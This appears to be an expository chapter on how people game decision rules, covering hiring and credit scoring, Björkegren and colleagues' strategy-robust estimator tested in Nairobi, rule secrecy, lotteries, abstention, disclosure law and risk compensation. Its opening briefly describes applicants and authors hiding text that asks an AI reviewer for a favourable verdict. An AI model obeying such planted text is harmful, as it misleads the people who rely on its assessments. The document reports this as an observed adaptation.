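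Applicants, and authors who submit papers for review, can include text meant for an AI that a human is unlikely to notice, such as a request for a favourable verdict. People have no reason to do this unless they expect an AI to read their work, so it is a clearer sign that they are adapting to AI assessment than a polished cover letter is.

Employers can test the skills that applicants claim to have. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a recruitment platform that scored résumés by how well their keywords matched the job, and then added an interview conducted and graded by AI. In one experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about skills. A keyword score gives people a reason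 to list skills they lack, but people also exaggerate to human readers, so the study can't show how much of the exaggeration was due to the score.

### Applicants who leave

Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the AI interview that exposed these claims, although it took 30 to 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues found that résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of the people who had skipped the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had taken it and failed. This suggests that many of those who dropped out weren't looking very hard for a job. The study had no group with a human interview of the same length, so it doesn't show how many people objected to the AI and how many to the extra work.

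Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued with their application by about 53%, and the drop was largest among women and the best-qualified applicants. The recorded format may be part of the reason. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of applicants' experiences with such interviews, cites research in which people spoke faster and gave more constrained answers when they had no live listener. The effect on women varies. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments in which AI recruitment tools led to better outcomes for women, in some cases more than doubling their share of the top applicants.

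Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI interviews, but these led to 12% more job offers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, adds that more of the applicants interviewed by AI started work and stayed in the short term. Talking to a machine therefore doesn't have to make applicants perform worse, at least when they know that a person will judge what they say.

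## Training a rule to expect manipulation

The employers and governments in the last section learned how people respond to a rule only after putting it into use. An institution could instead measure the response beforehand and fit its rule to the behaviour it expects. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for doing this, which they call strategy-robust, and tested it in the Kenyan app experiment mentioned earlier. They believe theirs was the first such rule used on real people, after a decade of theory and simulation.

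### Fitting the rule to shifted behaviour

Suppose the lender sets a credit limit for each applicant instead of approving or rejecting them. Its rule adds up the applicant's features, each multiplied by a weight:

credit limit = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Left alone, an applicant would show some natural level *x*⁰ of a feature. Björkegren and colleagues assume that moving away from it costs ½*c*(*x* − *x*⁰)², so each further step costs more than the last. The next step costs about *c* times the distance already moved, and it earns *β*. The applicant keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at

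*x* = *x*⁰ + *β* ÷ *c*

With several features, the same reasoning gives *x* = *x*⁰ + *C*⁻¹*β*, where *β* is the list of weights and *C* is a table of how hard it is to change each feature, which can differ from person to person. Its off-diagonal entries show whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. *α* doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, because everyone receives it whatever they do.

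Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β* · *x*⁰)²

where *y* is the limit the lender would have chosen if it had known everything about the applicant. The strategy-robust estimator minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β* · (*x*⁰ + *C*⁻¹*β*))²

The only difference is that *β* now appears twice, once as the weights and once as the cause of people's changed behaviour. The estimator therefore evaluates each candidate rule on the data that rule would produce. In the terms of performative prediction, it aims for the optimal model, not just a stable one.

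### Why it matters that people differ

If all applicants had the same costs, gaming would not reduce the lender's accuracy, because everyone's limit would rise by the same amount and the lender could subtract that amount from *α*, much as it raised the cut-off from 60 to 70. The applicants would still waste effort, which the estimator does not measure.

The damage happens because some applicants can game a feature and others can't. A high value may then come from a good borrower or from someone skilled at gaming the feature, and no adjustment to *α* can separate them.

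Suppose the lender uses two features, the number of credit accounts an applicant has (*x*₁) and the age of the oldest one (*x*₂). It measures each in standard deviations from the average, and the two are unrelated. In past data, *y* = 1.4*x*₁ + *x*₂, so the number of accounts is the better predictor. Half of the applicants can't change either feature. For the other half, *c* is 0.5 for the number of accounts and 4 for the age of the oldest. The weights and the eightfold difference in *c* come from a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, but the rest of this example is simpler than theirs.

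Ordinary regression finds the weights 1.4 and 1, which fit the past data perfectly. Once the lender uses them, an applicant who can game adds 1.4 ÷ 0.5 = 2.8 to the first feature and 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 to the second. This raises their limit by 4.17 more than they deserve, while the other half get exactly the right limit. If the lender subtracts the average gain from *α*, its average squared error for any pair of weights is

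(1.4 − *β*₁)² + (1 − *β*₂)² + (*β*₁² + *β*₂² ÷ 8)²

The first two terms are the information the lender loses by moving away from the weights that fit past data. The last term is the confusion that gaming adds. At equal weights, the feature that is easier to game contributes eight times as much to this term as the harder one. The total is lowest at weights of about 0.67 and 0.88.

A designer worried about an unreliable model might use LASSO instead, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so drops weak features. Here it reduces both weights by the same amount and drops the account's age first, although applicants can hardly fake that feature.

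| Rule | Weight on number of accounts | Weight on age of oldest | Error on past data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.69 |
| LASSO, with the penalty that turns out best in use | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| LASSO, with a penalty that leaves one feature | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Even with the best penalty, LASSO has nearly twice the error of the strategy-robust rule. The lender would also have trouble finding that penalty, because a smaller penalty always looks better on the past data.

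Gaming can also help a lender if the people it wants to reward find gaming easier than others do. In the online appendix to the journal version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case and its opposite, using one feature that is easy to change and one that people can barely change. In the first case, the ordinary rule's error falls from 24.6 on past data to 20.5 in use, and the strategy-robust rule cuts it to 10.4 while keeping almost the same weight on the easily changed feature. In the opposite case, the ordinary rule's error rises to 80.1, while the strategy-robust rule reduces the weight on that feature from 1.96 to 0.31 and has an error of 29.5. To use this, the designer has to know how gaming ability is related to the outcome, which ordinary training data don't show.

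### Pricing behaviour in Nairobi

To use the estimator, a lender needs to know each person's natural behaviour and how hard it is for people to change it. Björkegren and colleagues measured both with an app that recorded over a thousand indicators of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. They modelled the app on Kenya's digital credit apps, which turn such data into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time.

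The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid rewards through a new "challenge" each week. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

In some weeks participants got the same reward whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In others, the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250. A few participants lost money for each action instead. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour showed how readily people change what they do when paid. The researchers used these differences to estimate *c*, which measures how hard each behaviour is to change. The last column below is 1 ÷ *c*, the change the model predicts in a typical participant's week.

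| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting was the easiest behaviour to change, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on someone else. Some of the individual estimates are rough. For example, the estimate made without the model is about 25 extra texts for each cent offered, with a standard error of 16.

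At the other extreme, the estimated cost of lengthening one's average call is over three million on the same scale, so even a one-second increase would cost about $15,000. This figure is better read as a sign that participants hardly responded than as an actual cost. In a later survey, one respondent pointed out that anyone paid by the second could call a friend and leave the line open all day. Participants had only a week and a cap on their earnings, and may not have thought of it. A lender that relied on call length because it looked expensive to change could find that borrowers change it easily.

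People also differed in how easily they changed their behaviour. Those who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier. When the researchers also counted differences they could not explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### What disclosure cost

In the last part of the study, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they fitted a target description, such as being a high earner, a good scorer on a reasoning test, married or skilled with technology. For each target, the researchers trained a standard rule with LASSO and a strategy-robust rule. They limited each rule to three features so that people could read it on a small screen. The table shows what the two income rules paid, in cents.

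| Behaviour | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.12 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but reduced the penalty for sending texts, because almost anyone can send fewer texts for a week.

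The researchers told some participants only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour. A rule's error was the typical gap, in dollars, between what it paid people and what it would have paid them based on their true characteristics (the root mean squared error). These are the results for all targets pooled, with standard errors in brackets.

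| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |
| Disclosed, as the cost model had predicted | 7.78 (0.21) | 4.02 (0.02) |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error from 3.78 to 4.64, an increase of 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). If an institution also switched to a strategy-robust rule when it disclosed, its error would rise only to 4.13, an increase of 9.3% (standard error 4.2). The switch therefore removed 59% of the increase caused by disclosure (standard error 18.7), though the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it. The journal version's appendix gives the same errors, with slightly different standard errors.

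The 9.3% figure is based on a switch from a secret standard rule to a disclosed strategy-robust one, because that is the change a lender would be making. Relative to a secret strategy-robust rule, the loss from disclosure is about 11%.

Among disclosed rules, the strategy-robust ones had 11% lower error on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For the income target alone, the errors were 3.68 and 3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495).

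The cost model predicted the error of the disclosed strategy-robust rules well, but greatly overestimated how much people would game the standard ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works more by avoiding rules that invite a lot of gaming than by predicting gaming exactly. When the researchers removed the unexplained part of the differences between people from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responds at all.

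### How far to trust the 23%

The experiment probably overstates how much disclosure would worsen an average rule's performance. The researchers favoured targets for which the standard and strategy-robust rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are easy to game.

Some participants in the last part had earlier been paid for changing one of the same behaviours, so they might have been unusually practised. When the researchers dropped those cases, the disclosed strategy-robust rules still had a lower error than the disclosed standard rules (4.11 against 4.68). But the standard rules now had a higher error when kept secret (5.12) than when disclosed, so in this sample disclosure didn't reduce their accuracy. The 5.12 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.45, so this isn't proof that disclosure does no harm to accuracy. The evidence that strategy-robust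 rules do better under disclosure is therefore firmer than the estimate of how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

The phone data also predicted some targets poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income and in reasoning scores. A rule that ignored the phones and paid everyone the same would therefore have been only about 1% less accurate in an ordinary week. A lender with a much better model has more accuracy to lose when people game it, so neither percentage is likely to apply directly to that lender.

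The rules that participants faced differed slightly from those in the final version of the method. The researchers had to use preliminary cost estimates, and for most of the period their code had an error in how it handled gaming ability. They calculate that the typical strategy-robust rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement that the final version would have.

### Secrecy and retraining

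Most companies deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it. In the Kenyan experiment, standard rules kept secret were more accurate than strategy-robust rules that were disclosed. Participants who couldn't see the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded 39% of the time, compared with 75% for those who could.

But each challenge lasted less than a week. A real lender has to keep its rule secret for years, and the rule can seem safe until someone exploits it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

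If the lender with two features starts from ordinary regression and keeps retraining, the weight on the number of accounts goes from 1.40 to 0.42, 1.15 and 0.55, and eventually settles near 0.80. The error is then 0.92, only a little worse than the strategy-robust rule's 0.85, but in the first round it is 8.69. If the lender starts from the strategy-robust rule instead, retraining would move it away from that rule, as it did from the optimal forecast earlier, raising the weight on accounts from 0.67 to 0.92 and the error from 0.85 to 1.20.

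Björkegren and colleagues simulate a harsher case with three features, in which a random half of people can manipulate their features ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary regression has an error of 0.25 on past data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. With repeated retraining, the error still alternates between about 8,400 and 1,100 after a thousand rounds. The strategy-robust rule's error is 6.9. In the appendix, they retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round, and the error falls to 10.1 in the third round and ends at 7.2. A company that retrains instead of using a strategy-robust rule should therefore at least keep its old data and train on it too.

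They also simulated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained rules were nearly as accurate as the strategy-robust ones, but further rounds made them worse. The rule for reasoning scores ended up worse than if nobody had retrained it.

A simpler alternative is to leave out the features that are easy to change. In the same kind of simulation, restricting a LASSO rule for income to the half of the behaviours that were harder to change lowered its error after disclosure from 3.88 to 3.60, close to the strategy-robust rule's 3.59. For reasoning scores, leaving out the easily changed behaviours made the rule very slightly worse. The designer still needed to know which behaviours were easy to change.

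### Where the method might not carry over

A linear rule gives everyone the same reward for each extra text or call, but most loan decisions have a cut-off. With a cut-off, the formula for how much people change their behaviour would no longer apply, but the rule could still be fitted to predicted behaviour. The assumption about costs held up fairly well in Kenya, where behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, except that people responded less to losing money than to gaining it.

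Participants earned only about $4 a week on average in the final part, and never more than $10 from a challenge. This is close to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, but far less than the value of a mortgage or a job. Larger rewards would justify more effort, and a rule that stayed in force for years would give people time to share tricks and pay specialists for help. Measurements taken over a few weeks may therefore overstate how hard it is to manipulate a rule.

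Measuring these costs also took 19 weeks of recruitment and randomised payments before the researchers could train the rules they wanted to test. A lender that already uses a rule can start from that one, but it still has to vary the rule at random to see how people respond. To look for an easier way, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predicted costs were generally too low and had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in simulations, a rule for income built on these predictions achieved about four fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs. The predictions didn't help with reasoning scores.

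The estimator treats every change in behaviour as gaming. In an early version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) say that their model doesn't consider behaviours that cause the outcome. This is reasonable for the phone data, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, but not for a lender whose applicants respond to the rule by paying off their debts. If paying off debts is fairly easy, and easier for some people than for others, the estimator will tend to reduce the reward for doing so, even though it makes people better borrowers.

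## Disclosing, hiding or randomising the rule

People need to know something about a rule to game it, so an institution can try to prevent gaming by keeping its rule secret. In Nairobi, the rules were more accurate when participants couldn't see the formula.

The idea of hiding part of a rule is much older than machine learning. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. They also describe how American law schools responded to the published weights in the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

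Suppose a student has ten hours to revise, and each hour adds 10 marks in maths or 9 in history. If the grade is the average of the two marks, the student puts every hour into maths and gets 100 in maths and 0 in history, for a grade of 50. Now suppose the teacher will toss a coin to choose only one subject to test. Revising only maths still gives 50 on average, but half the time the mark is 0. A cautious student would prefer to spend 4.7 hours on maths and 5.3 on history, which guarantees a mark of about 47.

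Ederer and colleagues model an employee with two tasks, where only the employee knows which one is easier. If the pay formula is known, some employees will neglect a task, even if the employer offers a choice of formulas. An employer that announces two formulas and picks one at random afterwards can get both tasks done, but has to pay the employee for the extra risk. A known formula works better if the employer already knows which task the employee prefers, if the employee doesn't much mind risk, or if the employer doesn't need the employee to balance the tasks.

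This employee knows both formulas and the odds. Applicants facing a completely secret rule know less, so the institution knows less about what they will do.

### When secrecy hurts the lender

Applicants who can't see a rule try to guess it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that collected data from the public to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Some groups will guess better than others, and an applicant willing to pay off a debt to qualify may not know that it would help.

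Ghalme and colleagues ask whether secrecy is good for the institution itself. They take a rule designed for applicants who know it, and define

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess − error when people respond to the actual rule

If the price is positive, the institution should publish the rule. The table shows what happens if the lender uses its gaming-proof cut-off of 70 and keeps it secret. As before, applicants can profitably buy up to ten points.

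| Applicants believe the cut-off is | Who buys points | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55–64 | 10 |
| 69 | 59–68 | 10 |
| 70 (correct) | 60–69 | 0 |
| 71 | 61–70 | 1 |
| 75 | 65–74 | 5 |

A cut-off of 69 gives a different result from the real one for only one applicant, who starts at 69. But the good applicants who start at 60 to 68 all buy just enough points to reach 69, so the lender rejects ten good applicants, including the one who started at 69. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes, because strategic behaviour turns a small error in the guess into a much larger one in the decisions.

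They prove that everyone in this set is accepted if the rule is public and rejected if it is secret. Secrecy therefore helps the lender only if most of them are bad risks. If the lender had used the naive cut-off of 60 and applicants had believed it was 55, secrecy would have kept out ten bad risks and the price of opacity would have been negative.

A rule is certain to make more mistakes when secret than when public if the enlargement set, the people whose decisions change under secrecy, is more than twice as large as the number of mistakes the public rule makes. The rule misjudges each of these people either when it is public or when it is secret. If the public rule makes three mistakes and the set contains ten people, secrecy corrects at most three mistakes and creates at least seven.

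Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, simulating applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When they saw few, the lender wrongly rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. In one case based on the site's social network, a woman who already qualified changed her features after seeing mostly rejections among her contacts, and lost the loan.

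The Kenyan experiment suggests the opposite. One likely reason is that the app's payments rose gradually, so there was no cut-off for people to narrowly miss. Ghalme and colleagues also assume that the lender designs its rule as if applicants knew it. A lender that knew everyone believed the cut-off was 69 could use 69 and make only one mistake, but a lender that hides its rule usually doesn't know what people believe.

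Applicants may also rely on old rules, as when students look up last year's admission scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, where each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the institution's mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), which is ten if *γ* is 0.9. Part of the harm comes from lost information, because a rejected applicant who was guessing at the rule may not be showing their real features.

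### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also reveal part of its rule. Podimata notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard model of what people know in such cases. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) assume that the institution announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. They also assume that people change their features only if the change would get them accepted under every rule in the set.

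Suppose the lender announces that its cut-off is between 60 and 70 but secretly uses 60. Cautious applicants buy points only if they can reach 70, so those from 50 to 59 do nothing and the lender rejects them. Everyone from 60 up gets a loan, and the lender makes no mistakes. The good applicants from 60 to 69 still spend 55, although this time they didn't need to. If the lender announced a range of only 60 to 65, applicants from 55 to 59 would buy points and get loans.

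If a lender uses a single score, a range of cut-offs can't make it more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed the score. With several features, a set of rules sometimes can, because it can deter people whom no single weighted sum would separate from good applicants. In one simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published rule to 94.5% with a set of two and 99.2% with three. In their other tests, accuracy was usually highest with a moderate amount of ambiguity, which in one test also put the least burden on qualified people.

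These results depend on people being very cautious and on the real rule staying hidden. Once applicants learn that the lender always uses a cutoff of 60, those with scores from 50 to 59 will buy points again.

### Randomising near the cut-off

An institution that publishes the odds and makes a fresh draw for each person has no such secret to protect. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show how to set the odds so that nobody gains by gaming:

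increase in the chance of acceptance ≤ cost of the change ÷ value of acceptance

In the lender example, a point costs an applicant 1 and a loan is worth 10, so applicants gain nothing by buying points if each one raises their chance of a loan by at most 10 percentage points. Suppose the lender approves 10% of applicants at 55, 20% at 56 and so on, up to everyone at 64. With steps of exactly 10 percentage points, applicants could break even by buying points, so the steps should be very slightly smaller. Buying a point then costs more than it is worth, and everyone shows their real score.

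| Rule | Expected mistakes | Spent by good applicants | Correct decisions − spending ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60 | 10 | 0 | 91 |
| Cut-off of 65 | 5 | 15 | 94.5 |
| Cut-off of 70 | 0 | 55 | 95.5 |
| Lottery from 55 to 63 | 2.5 | 0 | 98.5 |

In the last column, spending equal to the value of one loan counts as one mistake. Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild conditions on costs, at least one of the best rules on this measure gives nobody a reason to change their features. This result fails if the designer gives spending less weight. A lender that cares only about its own mistakes would choose the cut-off of 70.

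Randomising can also improve accuracy if the cut-off can't go any higher. Suppose there are only two scores, half the population starts with each, only those who start with the higher score are qualified, and the burden of moving up is half the value of being accepted. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because everyone can reach the higher score. Accepting everyone with the higher score and a random half of those with the lower score removes the reason to move and is right 75% of the time.

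As with the raised cut-off, the promise is hard to keep, because once nobody is gaming, the lender would make fewer mistakes by quietly using a cut-off of 60. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. They suggest that restricting the information an institution receives, so that its scores are noisier, may be easier than making it ignore what it knows.

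A lottery can also choose between whole rules. Suppose one rule checks income and another checks credit history, and faking either costs 6. If the lender always uses the income rule, a bad risk will pay 6 to fake income and get a loan worth 10. If the lender instead picks the rule by coin toss after people apply, faking one feature buys a half chance of the loan, worth 5, and faking both costs 12, so neither is worthwhile. If faking each feature cost 4, bad risks would fake both, and if it cost 11, they would fake neither, with or without the lottery.

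*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) found the same pattern in simulations with three datasets. An equal mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. At the most favourable level of difficulty, the mixture was between 8 and 15 percentage points more accurate. Adding more trees helped little. The paper also simulated applicants who shared their results with each other. On credit card fraud data, a single secret tree did as well as the mixture or better at first, but fell behind within 100 shared results. The mixture kept its advantage because applicants who knew the odds still couldn't predict which tree would be drawn next.

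Ahmadi and colleagues' lender did better by showing applicants the rule it had drawn, but here that would let them game it.

A lottery treats identical applicants differently, which many people would consider unfair and some laws may forbid. Geary and Gouk reply that a strict cut-off also rejects qualified people, often those least able to game the rule. They add that applicants need a way to check that the draw was conducted honestly, such as an audit.

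### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier check

Instead of randomising, an institution could decline to decide when a score is too close to its cut-off. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models a classifier that does this. The institution loses 1 for each wrong decision and *c* for each abstention, which could represent the price of a manual review. A person benefits only if the classifier accepts them.

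In their main example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, people above 0 are qualified, and nobody finds it worthwhile to move more than *K*. Without abstention, everyone from −*K* to 0 moves up to 0 and gets accepted, which gives an average loss of *K* ÷ 4 when *K* is at most 2. If the institution abstains on every score between −*K* and *K*, unqualified people can't move far enough to be clearly accepted, so they stay put, while qualified people below *K* move up to *K*. The only loss then comes from reviewing the unqualified people between −*K* and 0, at *c* each, which averages *cK* ÷ 4. If *K* is 1 and *c* is 0.3, abstaining reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0.075.

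Whether abstention deters unqualified people depends on both costs:

- If *K* is at most 2 and a review costs less than half as much as a mistake, no unqualified person games the rule.
- If *K* is at most 2 but reviews cost more than that, the institution abstains on a narrower band, and the total distance that unqualified people move falls by a quarter.
- If gaming is cheaper, so that *K* is between 2 and 4, fewer unqualified people may game the rule, but each moves further. With cheap reviews, the total rises once *K* is above about 2.8.
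- If *K* is above 4, everyone can reach a clear acceptance, and abstention doesn't deter anyone.

The best abstention policy never leaves the institution worse off, because the institution can always choose not to abstain. But the model fixes the cut-off at 0. In this example, an institution that could raise its cut-off to *K* would make no mistakes and need no reviews when *K* is at most 2.

Reviews are more useful if they reveal a person's real quality and can lead to acceptance. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 70 or more, rejects everyone below 60 and reviews the rest. Bad risks gain nothing by buying enough points to be reviewed, and they can't afford to reach 70. Good applicants who score 60 to 69 can wait for the review instead of buying points. The lender makes no mistakes and pays for ten reviews, and the applicants save 55 compared with a cut-off of 70.

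### What the law makes lenders reveal

In the United States, lenders can't keep their decision rules entirely secret, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle rejected applicants to the specific reasons. These must be factors the lender actually used, and a statement that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. A rejected applicant therefore learns some of the features in the rule, but not their weights or the cut-off.

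The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This can reveal more than an American notice does. For example, an applicant who scored 57 and is told that 60 would have been enough learns the cut-off and can tell others.

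Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This covers many systems used for credit scoring and recruitment, even if a person makes the final decision. The article doesn't require the institution to reveal weights or thresholds. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

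Disclosure can also influence what people think is reasonable. Over 90% of American lenders use the FICO score, and Wang argues that publishing what it rewards leads consumers to accept the lenders' standards as natural and stop asking whether they are fair. Klenk (2023), who discusses this argument in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, doubts that such disclosure exploits a weakness, but agrees that disclosure can be manipulative if a company doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons to act.

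### When a claim costs nothing

AI assistants are an extreme case, because their makers publish how they should behave and users can say anything about themselves. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. If a user claims to be a pharmacist and asks about dangerous drug interactions, the assistant usually can't check, and typing the claim takes no effort. This is difficult because, as Braverman and Garg's results show, no fixed rule can tell apart two sets of features that people can move between freely.

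The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Each answer is then a policy, much like a lender's cut-off. Suppose 990 honest people and ten who mean harm send the pharmacist's message. If each honest person gains 1 from an answer, answering is worthwhile as long as each harmful person does less than 99 in damage.

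But if people learn that the claim works, more people who mean harm will make it. With 100 of them instead of ten, the limit falls from 99 to 9.9. A developer therefore has to judge the policy by who will send the message once the policy is known. If a question has little potential for harm, the answer can be the same whether or not the claim is true. If it is very dangerous, the constitution says that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

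If the assistant refuses, honest pharmacists don't get the help they asked for. A hospital can solve this by checking its staff's identities before giving them access to an assistant, because falsely claiming to be a pharmacist is then hard.

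## Why a more careful machine can invite more risk

An AI assistant that accepts people's claims is easy to exploit because typing a claim takes almost no effort. A car that always brakes for people in the road is easy to exploit for a similar reason, although pedestrians don't have to fake anything. Long before cars could drive themselves, economists and psychologists were arguing about risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when better protected, mostly in relation to seat belts.

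### Peltzman's offset and Wilde's thermostat

In 1966 the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would go on driving as before. A seat belt makes driving fast less dangerous for the driver, so some drivers will do more of it. Peltzman estimated that this response cancelled almost the whole gain. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

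The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this accepted level to a thermostat setting. If you open a window, the heating works harder until the room is back at the set temperature. Similarly, drivers who feel safer than they need to will speed up, and those who feel less safe will slow down. On this theory, better roads or brakes reduce accidents only while people misjudge the danger. A lasting reduction requires people to accept less risk, which an employer might achieve by rewarding accident-free work.

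Peltzman's and Wilde's theories both predict that people respond to a safety measure. In Peltzman's theory, the size of the response is an empirical question, while in Wilde's the response must cancel the whole safety gain.

### How much extra risk cancels a gain

The total harm a person can expect is

expected harm = number of risky acts × danger of each act

If the danger of each act falls by 80%, people have to do it five times as often to be back where they started.

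| Risky acts, compared with before | Expected harm, compared with before |
|---|---|
| The same number | 20% |
| Twice as many | 40% |
| Three times as many | 60% |
| Five times as many | 100% |
| Six times as many | 120% |

If a more careful machine makes a risk 80% less dangerous, people are still safer overall unless they take that risk at least five times as often. If the danger falls by only 10%, taking the risk about 11% more often cancels the improvement.

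How much extra risk people take depends on what the extra acts are worth to them. Suppose someone's first risky trip is worth 10, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, and each trip carries an expected harm of 5 on the same scale. They make the six trips worth at least 5, for a total expected harm of 30. A safety device then cuts the expected harm of each trip to 1, so they make all ten trips and the total falls to 10. That is a drop of two thirds, compared with 80% if they had still made only six trips, so the extra trips offset a small part of the gain in safety. The four extra trips also benefit the traveller, because they are worth 10 in total and add only 4 in harm.

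Wilde's result holds only if the value of further trips falls in one particular way. If the first trip is worth 30, the second 15, the third 10 and the *n*th 30 ÷ *n*, the person makes six trips when the danger of each trip is 5 and thirty when it is 1, so the expected harm is 30 both times. There is no general reason for people's preferences to take this form.

The example leaves out harm to other people. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt arrives sooner, but pedestrians bear part of the risk. This is why Peltzman's figures on pedestrian deaths mattered so much.

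### Seat belts, brakes and helmets

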